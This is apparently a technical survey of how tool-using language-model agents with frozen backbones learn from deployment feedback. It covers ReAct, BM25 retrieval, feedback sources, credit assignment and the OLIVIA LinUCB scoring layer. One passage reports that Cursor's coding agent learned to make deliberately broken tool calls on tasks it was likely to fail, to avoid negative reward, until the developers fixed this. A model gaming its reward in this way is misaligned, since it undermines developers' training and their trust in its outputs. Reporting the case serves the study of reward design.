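# Adapting Tool-Using Language-Model Agents from Deployment Feedback Without Fine-Tuning

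## Tool-using agents with a frozen model

A tool-using agent is a program in which a language model, called the backbone, carries out requests by calling other software, called tools, such as a search engine, a database or a link shortener. Most such agents don't improve with use because nothing in them changes from one task to the next. Researchers have been trying to make agents improve without changing the backbone, mostly by recording which choices worked and using that record to guide later ones.

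*OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a request these agents handle. A user organising a team-building event wants a short URL for the event details, some domain options for the link, and a list of available domains for branding it. The agent has three suitable tools, which are Bitly's shortening function and two functions of a service named URL Link Shortener, one to create a link and one to list domains. The agent, built on the small open model Qwen3-4B, received this request as the third in its stream of tasks. It sensibly began by writing that the user needed a short URL, but then made six tool calls, all of them wrong. The first was to a tool that lists new arrivals on streaming services, and a later one was to a music-torrent chart.

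The same request appeared again as task 935. The agent's first three calls still went to irrelevant film and streaming tools, but the next three were correct. Precision (P), the share of its picks that were correct, was 0.5, and recall (R), the share of the correct tools that it found, was 1. The usual score for such tests, F1, is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P+R). It rose from 0 at task 3 to 0.67, the highest score possible for an agent that uses all six calls on a three-tool task. Qwen's weights hadn't changed, but a small scoring layer between the model and the tools had been updated with feedback from the tasks in between. That layer, rather than Qwen's own word probabilities, also made the bad picks at task 3, so the early failure doesn't show how the model would have done without it.

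### The agent loop

Nearly all tool-using agents run the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, tool definitions and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back, repeating until the model returns a final message. An episode is the full run from the user's request to the final message.

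A tool definition consists of only a name, a line of description and a list of parameters, and the model has little other information about the tool. One of the example tools in Bolin's post is named as a weather forecast tool but described as providing weather alerts.

The research version of the loop is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). It starts from an agent that at step t has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the observations and actions so far. The agent picks its next action with probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where π is the policy, the rule for choosing an action given the context. *ReAct* enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action in L is called a "thought". It has no effect outside the agent and returns no observation, but it is added to the context and so influences later actions. The original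 experiments used PaLM-540B, a large Google model, with one to six human-written example runs in its prompt.

On the link request, a ReAct agent would write that it needs a short URL, call the shortener, read the result, write that domains are still missing, and call the function that lists them. If the shortener returned an error, the agent could read it and try Bitly. The agent can correct itself this way, but the process can go wrong. In a hand-labelled sample of ReAct's failures on multi-step Wikipedia questions, Yao and colleagues attributed 23% to searches that returned nothing useful and 47% to faulty reasoning, which includes getting stuck repeating the same thought and action.

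The context is discarded when an episode ends, so the next task starts from the same instructions and examples, and π is the same function as before. In Codex, the model keeps no state even between requests, so each request must include the conversation so far. An agent that works around a broken tool in one task will call it again in a later one. ReAct is therefore highly responsive within a task, but its policy stays fixed across tasks whatever feedback arrives.

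A fixed policy's only source of information beyond its backbone is its prompt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's results on tasks such as ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, to close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task at hand, and finds that small changes to the examples lower performance. Yao and colleagues had reported that performance was robust to the choice of prompt. If the later finding is right, a ReAct agent does well on tasks its author anticipated, and deployment feedback is one way to supply the information it needs for other tasks.

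### Chain-of-thought and BM25

Chain-of-thought prompting is one of two simpler fixed policies that often serve as comparisons. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which puts a few worked examples with their intermediate steps into the prompt so that the model writes out its own steps before answering. With eight such examples, PaLM-540B set a new best score on a benchmark of school mathematics problems. When the method is used to choose tools, the model reasons its way to a list of tools without seeing what any of them returns. Yao and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a "static black box", and in their sample invented facts or thoughts accounted for 56% of its failures and none of ReAct's. Chain-of-thought still scored slightly higher than ReAct on the Wikipedia questions, 29.4 against 27.4,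 but lower on checking factual claims, 56.3 against 60.9.

BM25 needs no language model. It is a ranking formula from search engines, and here it ranks tools by the words their texts share with the request:

$$\text{score}(q,T)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{f(w,T)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,T)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|T|/L\right)}$$

Here f(w,T) counts how often word w of the request q appears in the text of tool T, |T| is the length of that text, and L is the average length across tools. IDF(w) is large when few tools' texts contain w. The constant k₁, typically between 1.2 and 2, limits the credit for repeating a word, and b, typically around 0.75, penalises long texts.

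When BM25 matches on names alone, the function "URL Link Shortener.Get a list of domains" scores well on the event request, which contains "URL", "link", "list" and "domains". Bitly's "shorten" matches nothing, because plain BM25 treats "short" and "shorten" as different words. A streaming catalogue named "OTT details" gets some score because the user wrote "event details".

Agents use retrieval methods such as BM25 because tool libraries have grown, according to *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026), from dozens of hand-made functions to thousands of endpoints, too many to fit comfortably in a prompt. BM25 takes little compute and doesn't depend on the agent's model. Yu and colleagues got identical BM25 scores with two different models. But BM25 doesn't use the results of tool calls. The version used as a baseline in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) compares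 the request only with tool names, descriptions and parameter schemas, so a well-described tool that always fails stays at the top of the ranking.

### Why the backbone stays frozen

A model is frozen when nobody updates its weights after deployment. Often the developer has no choice, because many companies rent a model through an API and never hold its weights. *CASCADE* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rules out gradient-based training. Some vendors have offered to fine-tune models for their customers, but OpenAI stopped accepting self-serve fine-tuning jobs from new organisations on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027.

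Developers who have the weights have other reasons to keep them frozen. Training can take far more hardware: the gradient-based method that Guo and colleagues used for comparison needed several high-end GPUs, while their own method, which leaves the model unchanged, needed less than 4 GB of GPU memory. Training on new tasks can also damage performance on old ones. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, among the drawbacks of adapting the model itself. Changes stored outside the model are also easier to audit. A team has to retest the weights after every update, but it can inspect a table of scores or a folder of notes and delete it if something goes wrong.

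Jiang and colleagues note that a frozen model's own abilities may limit what developers can gain by adapting the system around it. Guo and colleagues ran into this limit on a medication-recommendation task with Qwen3-4B, where every method they tried failed, including the one that updated weights. They take this to mean that learning during deployment needs a model that succeeds at least sometimes.

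A provider can also retire a frozen model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, after six months' notice, and advises customers to run representative requests on both the old model and the replacement before switching. Anything an agent learned in a form tied to the old model may not carry over to the replacement.

### Where learning can still happen

When a model's weights are frozen, a developer can adapt the agent by changing the model's input or by intervening after the model finishes its computation and before the agent acts. *Memento-Skills* (2026) concludes that all adaptation must come through the input, which is true of much of the field but leaves out the second approach.

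On the input side, an agent can update its tool index, the stored text or vectors that a retriever uses to find tools, so that a tool that keeps failing on one kind of request ranks lower for those requests. It can also write memory text, which consists of notes from past tasks, and add the notes to the prompt when they look relevant. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a commercial version that stores the notes as files developers can export and manage. The broadest thing to update is the agent's configuration. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) calls everything wrapped around the model the "harness", including the system prompt, skill files and the code that runs the loop, and examines methods that rewrite progressively more of it.

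The scoring layer from the link-shortening example works on the output side. It rates each tool using the hidden state, the vector of numbers the model computes just before it names an action. Yu and colleagues treat tool selection as a contextual bandit, a repeated choice in which only the chosen option's reward is visible. A related approach keeps a table of returns, which record how past actions in similar situations turned out, and uses it to raise or lower the probabilities the model assigns to its next action.

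These options need different levels of access to the model. Memory text works with any model that accepts a prompt. Hosted APIs generally don't return hidden states, so a scoring layer like OLIVIA's needs a model whose weights the developer can run. The layer also works only with that model, because another model's hidden states are different vectors. Notes in plain English can be reused with other models.

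All of this counts as online learning, meaning that the policy changes during use, after each piece of feedback. Guo and colleagues exclude Reflexion and TextGrad from deployment-time learning because these methods let a model criticise and revise its attempt at a single problem, and the improvement doesn't carry over to the next task. They also exclude DSPy and GEPA, which tune prompts on a fixed training set and then deploy the result unchanged. GEPA does count as online learning when it keeps updating the prompt during use. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* runs it this way on streams of tasks, rewriting part of the system prompt as it goes.

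### How tasks come back

An agent can benefit from experience only if later tasks resemble earlier ones, and how closely they do varies widely. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends separately testing near-duplicates, unseen variants of a familiar kind of task, and distinct new tasks, because otherwise copying the nearest old answer can be mistaken for learning.

Repeated tasks are easy to improve on. The team-building requests at positions 3 and 935 were identical, so a lookup table of past successes would have handled the repeat. Better results on repeated tasks are weak evidence of better results on new ones.

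Related tasks share tools or steps but not wording. Another user might want a short link to a wedding page, or a branded domain for a newsletter. The learner has to connect the new situation with the old one to do better on these tasks, and it can connect them incorrectly. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites evidence that, in some settings, storing raw records of past runs can make an agent worse on later tasks, while storing more abstract lessons does not.

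Disjoint tasks have almost nothing in common, as when an agent moves from payroll to laboratory data. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tested something close to this by taking the two users in its test set whose tasks overlapped least and giving each the memory built up for the other. After further updates, the swapped memory did about as well as one built from scratch, so the earlier experience gave no clear head start but did no lasting harm.

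### Five conditions for online learning to pay

The benefit of letting an agent learn during deployment depends on five conditions. If any of them fails badly, the benefit disappears or becomes a loss.

1. Similar decisions recur. Yu and colleagues put the recurrence at the level of single choices: whole tasks may differ while the same local decision, such as which tool shortens a link, comes up again and again. This is weaker than asking for repeated tasks, but a stream of disjoint ones still fails it.

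2. Feedback tells good actions from bad. In the OLIVIA experiments every pick earned a 1 or a 0 according to a list of correct tools. A deployed agent has no such list, and may learn only that the user seemed unhappy at the end. An agent that never succeeds has nothing to tell its options apart.

3. There is enough feedback for the number of options. OLIVIA keeps a separate estimate for each tool and updates only the one it has just called. With 3,000 tools and six calls per task, trying each tool once would take 500 tasks.

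4. What was learned stays true. Tools change their behaviour, users change their habits and vendors retire models. An estimate that was right in March can be a reason to choose badly in June.

5. No fixed policy already has the knowledge. If a better description, a few well-chosen examples or a stronger backbone would settle the matter on the first task, learning it from hundreds of mistakes is a waste.

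Some of these factors work against each other. Requests that repeat word for word more often are easier to learn, but it is also easier for a developer to notice them and write the answers into the prompt. A large tool library takes longer to learn, which makes it more likely that some of the tools will change before learning ends.

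## Feedback on single actions

An agent that learns during use needs feedback on its choices. Action-level feedback covers one action, such as a tool call, and task-level feedback covers the whole episode. On the link-shortening request, after its first call, the agent would learn from action-level feedback that a streaming catalogue was the wrong tool. Task-level feedback would be one verdict after the sixth call, perhaps that the user never got a link.

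Feedback also varies in how many options it covers. Bandit feedback covers only the tool the agent called, whereas full information covers every tool it could have called. If the agent is told only that the streaming catalogue was wrong, it has ruled out one tool in a library that may hold thousands. Full information would also have shown that the link tools were right. Deployed agents mostly get bandit feedback, because judging a call the agent made is much easier than working out what every other call would have done. For this reason, *Online-Optimized RAG for Tool Use and Function Calling* (Pan, Li and Wang, 2025) uses a learner that needs to know only whether the chosen tool was right, since users may not know which tool was best.

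### Dividing credit among steps

Task-level feedback doesn't show which steps caused the success or failure, and working that out is called credit assignment. Suppose a request needs three calls, and the agent calls Bitly's shortener (right), a streaming catalogue (wrong) and the domain list (right). Action-level feedback gives the calls 1, 0 and 1. If the task counts as failed, task-level feedback gives all three a 0, and the learner penalizes the two correct calls along with the wrong one.

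Over many tasks the errors average out, but slowly. If a task succeeds only when all three of its calls are right, and the agent gets each call right half the time, independently, then a correct first call is followed by failure three times out of four. With n calls and accuracy p, a correct call is rewarded with probability $p^{\,n-1}$, which is 1 in 32 for six calls at p = 0.5 and 1 in 100 for three calls at p = 0.1. The signal is therefore weakest at the start, when the agent makes the most mistakes.

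Partial credit helps somewhat. If the final reward in a three-call task is the share of calls that were correct, a correct first call earns 2/3 on average and a wrong one 1/3. But a correct first call followed by two wrong ones earns 1/3, and a wrong first call followed by two correct ones earns 2/3, so the reward from a single task can still be misleading about the first call.

Real runs mix correct and incorrect steps. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. In failed runs on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, 64.3% of the steps were correct, so a learner that treated every step as a mistake would be wrong about nearly two-thirds of them. The share of correct steps in failed runs was 47.3% on simulated customer service and about a quarter on two sets of research questions. In successful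 runs, between 3.8% and 14% of the steps were incorrect.

These labels follow an error-propagation rule, under which every step that depends on a mistake also counts as incorrect until the agent corrects the mistake. If an agent looks up the wrong customer and then calls the right refund tool on that customer's order, the refund step is also labelled incorrect. This is reasonable for deciding whether a run is going well, but a learner that keeps a score for each tool would lower the refund tool's score for a mistake made in the lookup. Fan and colleagues tested the rule by having models pick the best of eight runs. Dropping it lowered accuracy with two of the three models that labelled the steps, from 64.2% to 50.9% and from 58.5% to 52.8%, and raised it with the third, from 49.1% to 52.8%. They did not test the rule's effect on a learner that scores tools.

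### Where the signal can come from

| Source | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution status | Almost none | None | Passes a wrong call that runs without an error |
| Check of the resulting state | A developer writes a check for each kind of task | Short | Rejects valid alternative results; misses skipped steps that leave the same end state |
| LLM judge | A model call for each step or task | Seconds | Varies with the model, the instructions and the run |
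| User acceptance or thumbs-down | None, but most users give no feedback | Seconds to hours | Mixes personal taste with correctness; often concerns the whole reply |
| Match with a reference answer | Expert time for each task | None once the reference exists | Rejects good tools that the reference omits |

Execution status shows only whether a call ran, so the call to the streaming catalogue would count as a success even for a user who wanted a short link. Status can also count against the agent unfairly, because a valid web address sometimes returns an error that the agent didn't cause. Fan and colleagues label such steps neutral.

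A state check compares the database, files or calendar after the run with what the task required, so it misses faults in how the agent got there. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk where a refund goes through even if the agent never checked that the order was eligible, as it would with a real payments service. Of the 300 faults Mohammadi planted in correct runs, 175 left the required refund or escalation intact. State checks can also reject good work. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 runs from four tool-calling benchmarks and found that the official verdict was wrong in 92 of them (18.5%). Some of those errors came from state comparisons too rigid to accept a valid alternative result, and others from mistakes in the reference answers.

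An LLM judge's reliability depends heavily on what it reads. In Mohammadi's experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the clean ones. Where a fault left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged the faulty run exactly as often as the clean run it came from, so it could not detect these faults. When told to check every step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. It still missed most of the cases where the agent had added an invented promise to its reply. An 8-billion-parameter model given the same step-checking instructions flagged every clean run.

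Even with a perfect record on 100 clean runs, the judge's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only one run in twenty were faulty, nearly half its flags would be wrong. Mohammadi also used artificial faults, planting one in each copy of a fixed six-step script. On the natural runs that Fan and colleagues collected, the best of 20 models agreed with the human label on 81.6% of steps and found the first error in 65.8% of runs. Qwen3-4B, one of the two models that OLIVIA ran on, agreed on 55.9% of steps without its reasoning mode, so a small agent would be a poor judge of its own calls. Judges can also be inconsistent. Vaghasiya and colleagues scored one unchanged setup 23 times with a benchmark's LLM judge and got results from 57.9% to 76.8%.

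User behaviour can be a very good signal when each action is visible to the user. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, which is better than showing nothing only when p is above 25%. The reward values therefore set how likely acceptance must be before the system should interrupt the user. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor updates the model's weights, but a learner outside a frozen model could use the same reward.

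Few agents get feedback this dense. According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), thumbs and short replies are sparse, noisy and mostly limited to accepting or rejecting, and only a minority of chat turns carry an explicit correction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also calls such feedback noisy for learning. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) disagree in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had two models revise replies that users had criticised, with and without seeing the criticism. Seeing it raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. An LLM judge scored these revisions and agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations, so the size of the gains is uncertain. On errors the researchers had planted, agreement was high and the gains remained.

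Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that an LLM judge is a poor substitute for the user. They asked a judge to compare revisions written with and without the user's feedback, using real conversations in which only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem. The judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Many user comments are personal, however, which limits their use to a learner shared by many people. A filter model judged that only 47.9% of the comments should apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan.

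Developers must also decide how to score actions that get no feedback. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they originally discarded training examples in which Cursor's coding agent had made an invalid tool call. The agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. They fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples. A scoring layer outside the model has a simpler version of the same problem. If the program skips the update whenever a call crashes, crashes never lower the tool's score.

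### When a label for one action misleads

Even a label given in good faith can teach an agent the wrong lesson. Suppose an agent tracing a lost parcel asks one carrier, finds nothing, and then finds the parcel with a second carrier. The first query was useful because it ruled out a carrier. A reward of 0 would teach the agent to skip that carrier, while a reward of 1 would teach it that empty searches are fine. Fan and colleagues introduced their neutral label for such steps, but whether an exploratory step was useful often becomes clear only later in the run. Even the strongest judges they tested had more trouble with neutral steps than with correct or incorrect ones, and often marked them correct.

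Reference lists of correct tools can be incomplete when several tools do the same job. In *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found five tools that could handle a request to list historical events on a given date, but the benchmark listed only one of them. They broke 7,360 benchmark requests into single-tool parts and found an unlisted equivalent for 67.9% of the parts. This figure is an estimate because language models judged the matches, with instructions to answer "no" when unsure.

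A learner trained on such a list gets a 0 for four of the five good tools and comes to prefer the fifth, which then looks like skill. Zhu and colleagues compared two search models before and after fine-tuning for finding tools. When they gave credit for equivalent tools, the gain from fine-tuning fell from 6.4 to 4.5 points for the smaller model and from 7.2 to 3.8 for the larger. The incomplete lists therefore accounted for 30% of the apparent improvement in the smaller model and 47% in the larger.

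A necessary step can also look useless when its benefit appears later or not at all. At Mohammadi's support desk, the eligibility check changes nothing the customer can see, and a full-price refund for an eligible order has the same outcome without it. Rewarding completed refunds would not teach a learner to keep the check, and its importance would become clear only when an ineligible customer received a refund.

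### The reward in OLIVIA

OLIVIA learns from a match with a reference list. Each task e comes with a list $G_e$ of the tools it requires, in which a tool appears twice if the task needs it twice. After the agent picks action $a_{e,t}$ at step t, its reward is

$$r_{e,t}=\mathbf{1}\left[a_{e,t}\in G^{\text{rem}}_{e,t}\right]$$

where $G^{\text{rem}}_{e,t}$ is the part of the list that earlier calls haven't matched yet. The reward is 1 if the tool is in that remainder and 0 otherwise, and a match removes one copy of the tool from the list. On task 935, the second attempt at the link request, the agent's six calls earned 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. If the agent had called Bitly's shortener a second time, that call would have earned 0.

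This solves credit assignment by giving each call its own score, but the score depends only on the tool's name. A call with the wrong arguments still scores 1, and so do calls made in the wrong order. At the support desk, the agent could issue the refund before checking eligibility and get a 1 for both calls.

The lists also seem to omit some tools that would work and require some that aren't needed. In one published example, the user asks for action films from the 1990s, and the agent gets a 0 for "OTT details.Search" because the list contains "OTT details.Advanced Search" instead. The list for the link request requires both Bitly's shortener and the other service's function for creating a link, although either would probably have given the user a short URL. Yu and colleagues calculate F1 from the same lists that supply the reward, so learning a quirk of the lists raises the agent's score.

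Live requests come without such a list. For these, Pan and colleagues suggest that the signal could come from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or from rule-based checks of success, with an LLM or a rule judging each step of a longer task. A thumbs-down on the final answer is task-level feedback unless the task took a single call, so longer tasks need the step judge, with the error rates above. An agent that asks the user to approve every call would get a signal closer to OLIVIA's, but it would constantly interrupt the user. Expert review is accurate but slow. Vaghasiya and colleagues needed 89 hours to review their 496 runs, about 10.8 minutes each, and at that rate 1,000 tasks would take 180 hours.

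In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the list also limits the length of each episode, because the agent may make only as many calls as there are tools on the list, plus a few extra. A deployed agent has to decide for itself when to stop.

Yu and colleagues tested how much step-level reward matters by running the learner with a reward for each step, a reward only at the end, or both.

| Measure | Final reward only | Step-level reward only | Both rewards |
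|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.323 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| Best action chosen | 36.2% | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| Regret at 100 rounds | 56.3 | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Parameter error | 16.48 | 0.00 | 3.04 |

Regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. Parameter error is the squared distance between the learner's estimated reward weights and the true ones. Step-level reward did far better than final-only reward on every measure. Yu and colleagues call the combination of the two the strongest, but the results don't really support this. Compared with step-level reward alone, the combination had the same F1, chose the best action 0.2 points more often, had slightly higher regret, and raised the parameter error from 0.00 to 3.04. The final reward probably made the estimates less accurate because it also depends on the other steps, though not by enough to change which action ranked first.

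Yu and colleagues also ran the test under favorable conditions, on synthetic streams where the reward is a linear function of the situation, as OLIVIA's learner assumes. The test is good evidence that credit assignment matters when nothing else goes wrong. It can't show how step-level rewards from an unreliable judge would compare with a reliable verdict at the end of the task, and a real deployment may have to choose between the two.

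### Learning when only some rounds get feedback

OLIVIA gets a reward after every call. A deployed agent is more likely to get feedback on a small fraction of its calls, because reviewers and strong judges cost money. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, study this situation for a system that chooses which of K language models should answer each prompt. The mathematics is the same if the options are tools. There are T rounds, the system describes each prompt with d numbers, and it can ask for feedback m times, where m is much smaller than T. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their algorithms keep regret below a level that grows as

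$$\frac{dT}{\sqrt{m}}\ \text{ with full information,}\qquad dT\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}\ \text{ with bandit feedback.}$$

Limiting feedback to m of the T rounds multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{T/m}$, so feedback on one round in a hundred makes it ten times as large. Dividing by T gives a bound on the average loss per round, which is $d\sqrt{K/m}$ for bandit feedback. This bound depends on how many labels the system has collected, whatever share of the traffic they cover. The number of labels needed for a given bound grows in proportion to K, so going from 6 options to 3,000 takes 500 times as many labels if the learner treats every option separately, as this one does.

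The system also chooses which rounds to label. Under bandit feedback, each time a model has answered T/m prompts, the algorithm requests a label for the one that would reduce its uncertainty most, which is roughly the prompt least like those already labeled. Wei and colleagues compared this with the simpler method of labeling the current prompt, using 60,000 rounds and six models. Choosing from past prompts reduced regret from 3,790 to 3,583 (about 5%) with 1,000 labels, and from 2,538 to 1,839 (28%) with 10,000. With full information, it gave no clear benefit, and at 1,000 labels its regret was slightly higher (673 against 632).

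The kind of feedback affected regret much more than the method of choosing rounds did. Regret was 673 with full information on 1,000 rounds, but 1,568 with bandit feedback on 20,000 rounds. The full-information rounds contained 6,000 individual scores, less than a third as many as the bandit rounds. If an expert is already spending ten minutes on a failed run, it is probably worth asking which tool would have been right as well as whether the chosen one was wrong.

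These results assume that the feedback is as good as a person's, that its errors are independent from round to round, and that the system can get feedback on old answers, so it must store them. An LLM judge that tends to approve everything breaks the independence assumption, and more labels from the same judge won't correct the bias. The guarantees also assume that the system picks the rounds to label. With thumbs-down buttons, users pick the rounds, and they can only report mistakes they notice.

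## Tool choice as a contextual bandit

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees a description of the situation before each choice, and the best option can depend on the situation. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used this idea to choose stories for Yahoo's front page. The context described the visitor, the options were the articles then available, and a click earned a reward of 1. For a tool-using agent, the context describes the request and the work so far, and the options are the tools.

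In each round t the learner sees a context, picks an option $a_t$ and receives a reward for that option only. Li and colleagues define the regret after T rounds as

$$R(T)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_{t,a_t^*}-r_{t,a_t}\right)\right]$$

Here $a_t^*$ is the option with the highest expected reward in that round's context. If the best tool for a request works 90% of the time and the agent calls one that works 50% of the time, that call adds 0.4 to the regret, even if it succeeds. An agent that keeps making the same mistake has linear regret, which grows in proportion to $T$. A successful learner has sublinear regret, so its average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

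A learner that always picks the option with the highest estimate can have linear regret, because one unlucky failure may permanently lower a good tool's ranking. The simplest remedy is to pick at random in a small fraction of rounds, but in a library of 3,000 tools nearly every random pick would be wasted. LinUCB, which Li and colleagues introduced and OLIVIA borrows, instead explores options whose value in the current context is still uncertain.

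### How LinUCB scores an option

LinUCB assumes that the expected reward is a linear function of the context. If the context is a vector u of d numbers, each option a has an unknown weight vector $\theta_a^*$ such that $\mathbb{E}[r\mid u,a]=u^\top\theta_a^*$. The learner estimates these weights from the rounds s in which it chose a, using ridge regression, which fits the rewards while penalising large weights:

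$$\hat\theta_a=\arg\min_\theta\ \sum_s\left(r_s-u_s^\top\theta\right)^2+\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat\theta_a=A_a^{-1}b_a,\qquad A_a=I+\sum_s u_su_s^\top,\qquad b_a=\sum_s r_su_s$$

where I is the identity matrix. $A_a$ records the kinds of context in which the learner has tried option a, and $b_a$ records where it paid off. The predicted reward in a new context u is $u^\top\hat\theta_a$.

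This prediction is unreliable if the learner has rarely tried a in contexts like u. Li and colleagues point out that ridge regression also has a Bayesian reading, in which the uncertainty about the weights is a Gaussian distribution with covariance $A_a^{-1}$. The predicted reward then has standard deviation $\sqrt{u^\top A_a^{-1}u}$. LinUCB adds α times this amount as a bonus and picks the option with the highest total, called the upper confidence bound:

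$$\text{score}(a)=u^\top\hat\theta_a+\alpha\sqrt{u^\top A_a^{-1}u}$$

If $u$ has length 1 and the learner has tried $a$ exactly $n$ times, always in context $u$, the bonus is $\alpha/\sqrt{n+1}$. It starts at $\alpha$, drops to $0.71\alpha$ after one try, and reaches $0.1\alpha$ after 99.

After observing the reward r, the learner adds $uu^\top$ to $A_a$ and $ru$ to $b_a$. Adding $uu^\top$ is a rank-one update, which changes the matrix in only one direction, so the learner can correct the inverse directly with the Sherman–Morrison formula:

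$$A_a^{-1}\leftarrow A_a^{-1}-\frac{(A_a^{-1}u)(A_a^{-1}u)^\top}{1+u^\top A_a^{-1}u}$$

This takes on the order of d² operations, while inverting the matrix from scratch takes on the order of d³. With d = 2,560, that is about 6.6 million operations instead of 17 billion.

LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard context-free bandit on more than 33 million logged events from Yahoo. Li and colleagues compressed over 1,000 features per visitor to six.

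### OLIVIA's loop

The last layer of a language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score $w^\top u$, where u is the hidden state and w is a fixed vector for that token. Yu and colleagues noticed that this has the same form as LinUCB's prediction, with the hidden state as the context. OLIVIA replaces the fixed vector for each tool with weights that change with feedback. It works as follows:

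1. Before the first task, set $A_a$ to the identity matrix for every tool, and set $b_a$ to the average of the input embeddings of the tokens in the tool's name. An input embedding is the vector with which the model represents a token on its way in.
2. At each step of a task, the frozen model writes a thought. OLIVIA reads the last layer's hidden state at the position just before the name of the next action.
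3. OLIVIA computes the LinUCB score of every tool still available.
4. The agent calls the tool with the highest score. Each tool has a maximum number of calls per task, and OLIVIA removes it from the list when it reaches that number.
5. The agent observes a reward of 1 or 0.
6. OLIVIA updates $A_a^{-1}$ and $b_a$ for the tool that the agent called, and for no other tool.

OLIVIA keeps its matrices and vectors from one task to the next, so it can learn across tasks. With this layer, it scored higher than the static ReAct agent on all four of Yu and colleagues' benchmarks. OLIVIA never discounts old observations, which is reasonable as long as the tools don't change.

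The model still writes the thoughts, but the scoring layer now chooses the tool from the hidden state they produce, so the choice may not match the thought. On task 935, the second attempt at the link-shortening request, the model wrote "All tasks are completed", and the scoring layer then correctly called Bitly's shortener. After the thought "The final answer is ready", the scoring layer went on to call the domain list.

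### An example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers and α = 1. Tool A starts with weights (0.6, 0.4) and tool B with (0.5, 0.2). The first request has the context (1, 0), so the starting predictions are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. Both tools get a bonus of 1 because neither has any data. The total is 1.6 for A and 1.5 for B, so the agent calls A.

The call to tool A fails. The first diagonal entry of A's $A_a$ is now 2, while its $b_a$ stays at (0.6, 0.4), so its weights become (0.3, 0.4). When the same context comes up again, A scores 0.3 + 0.71 = 1.01 and B scores 1.5, so the agent calls B. The call succeeds, which changes B's $b_a$ to (1.5, 0.2), its weights to (0.75, 0.2), and its score in this context to 0.75 + 0.71 = 1.46.

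The table shows the scores for three contexts that might come next.

| Next context | Score of A | Score of B | Tool called |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the same as before | 0.30 + 0.71 = 1.01 | 0.75 + 0.71 = 1.46 | B |
| (0.8, 0.6), partly similar | 0.48 + 0.82 = 1.30 | 0.72 + 0.82 = 1.54 | B |
| (0, 1), unrelated | 0.40 + 1.00 = 1.40 | 0.20 + 1.00 = 1.20 | A |

In the partly similar context, A initially had the higher prediction, 0.72 against 0.52, but two calls in a different context reversed the order. The learner has generalised correctly if the partly similar context came from a wedding invitation that also needs a short link, but it has ranked the wrong tool first if the context came from a payroll request that merely resembles the first request. In the unrelated context, the learner has gained nothing, and the agent calls A based only on its starting score.

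### Regret bounds and the dimension

LinUCB's bonus comes from a confidence interval that Li and colleagues derived by assuming that an option's past rewards are independent of one another given the contexts. That assumption fails because the algorithm uses earlier rewards to decide which option to try next. In *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári name Li and colleagues among several groups that made this mistake, and derive intervals that stay valid when choices depend on past data.

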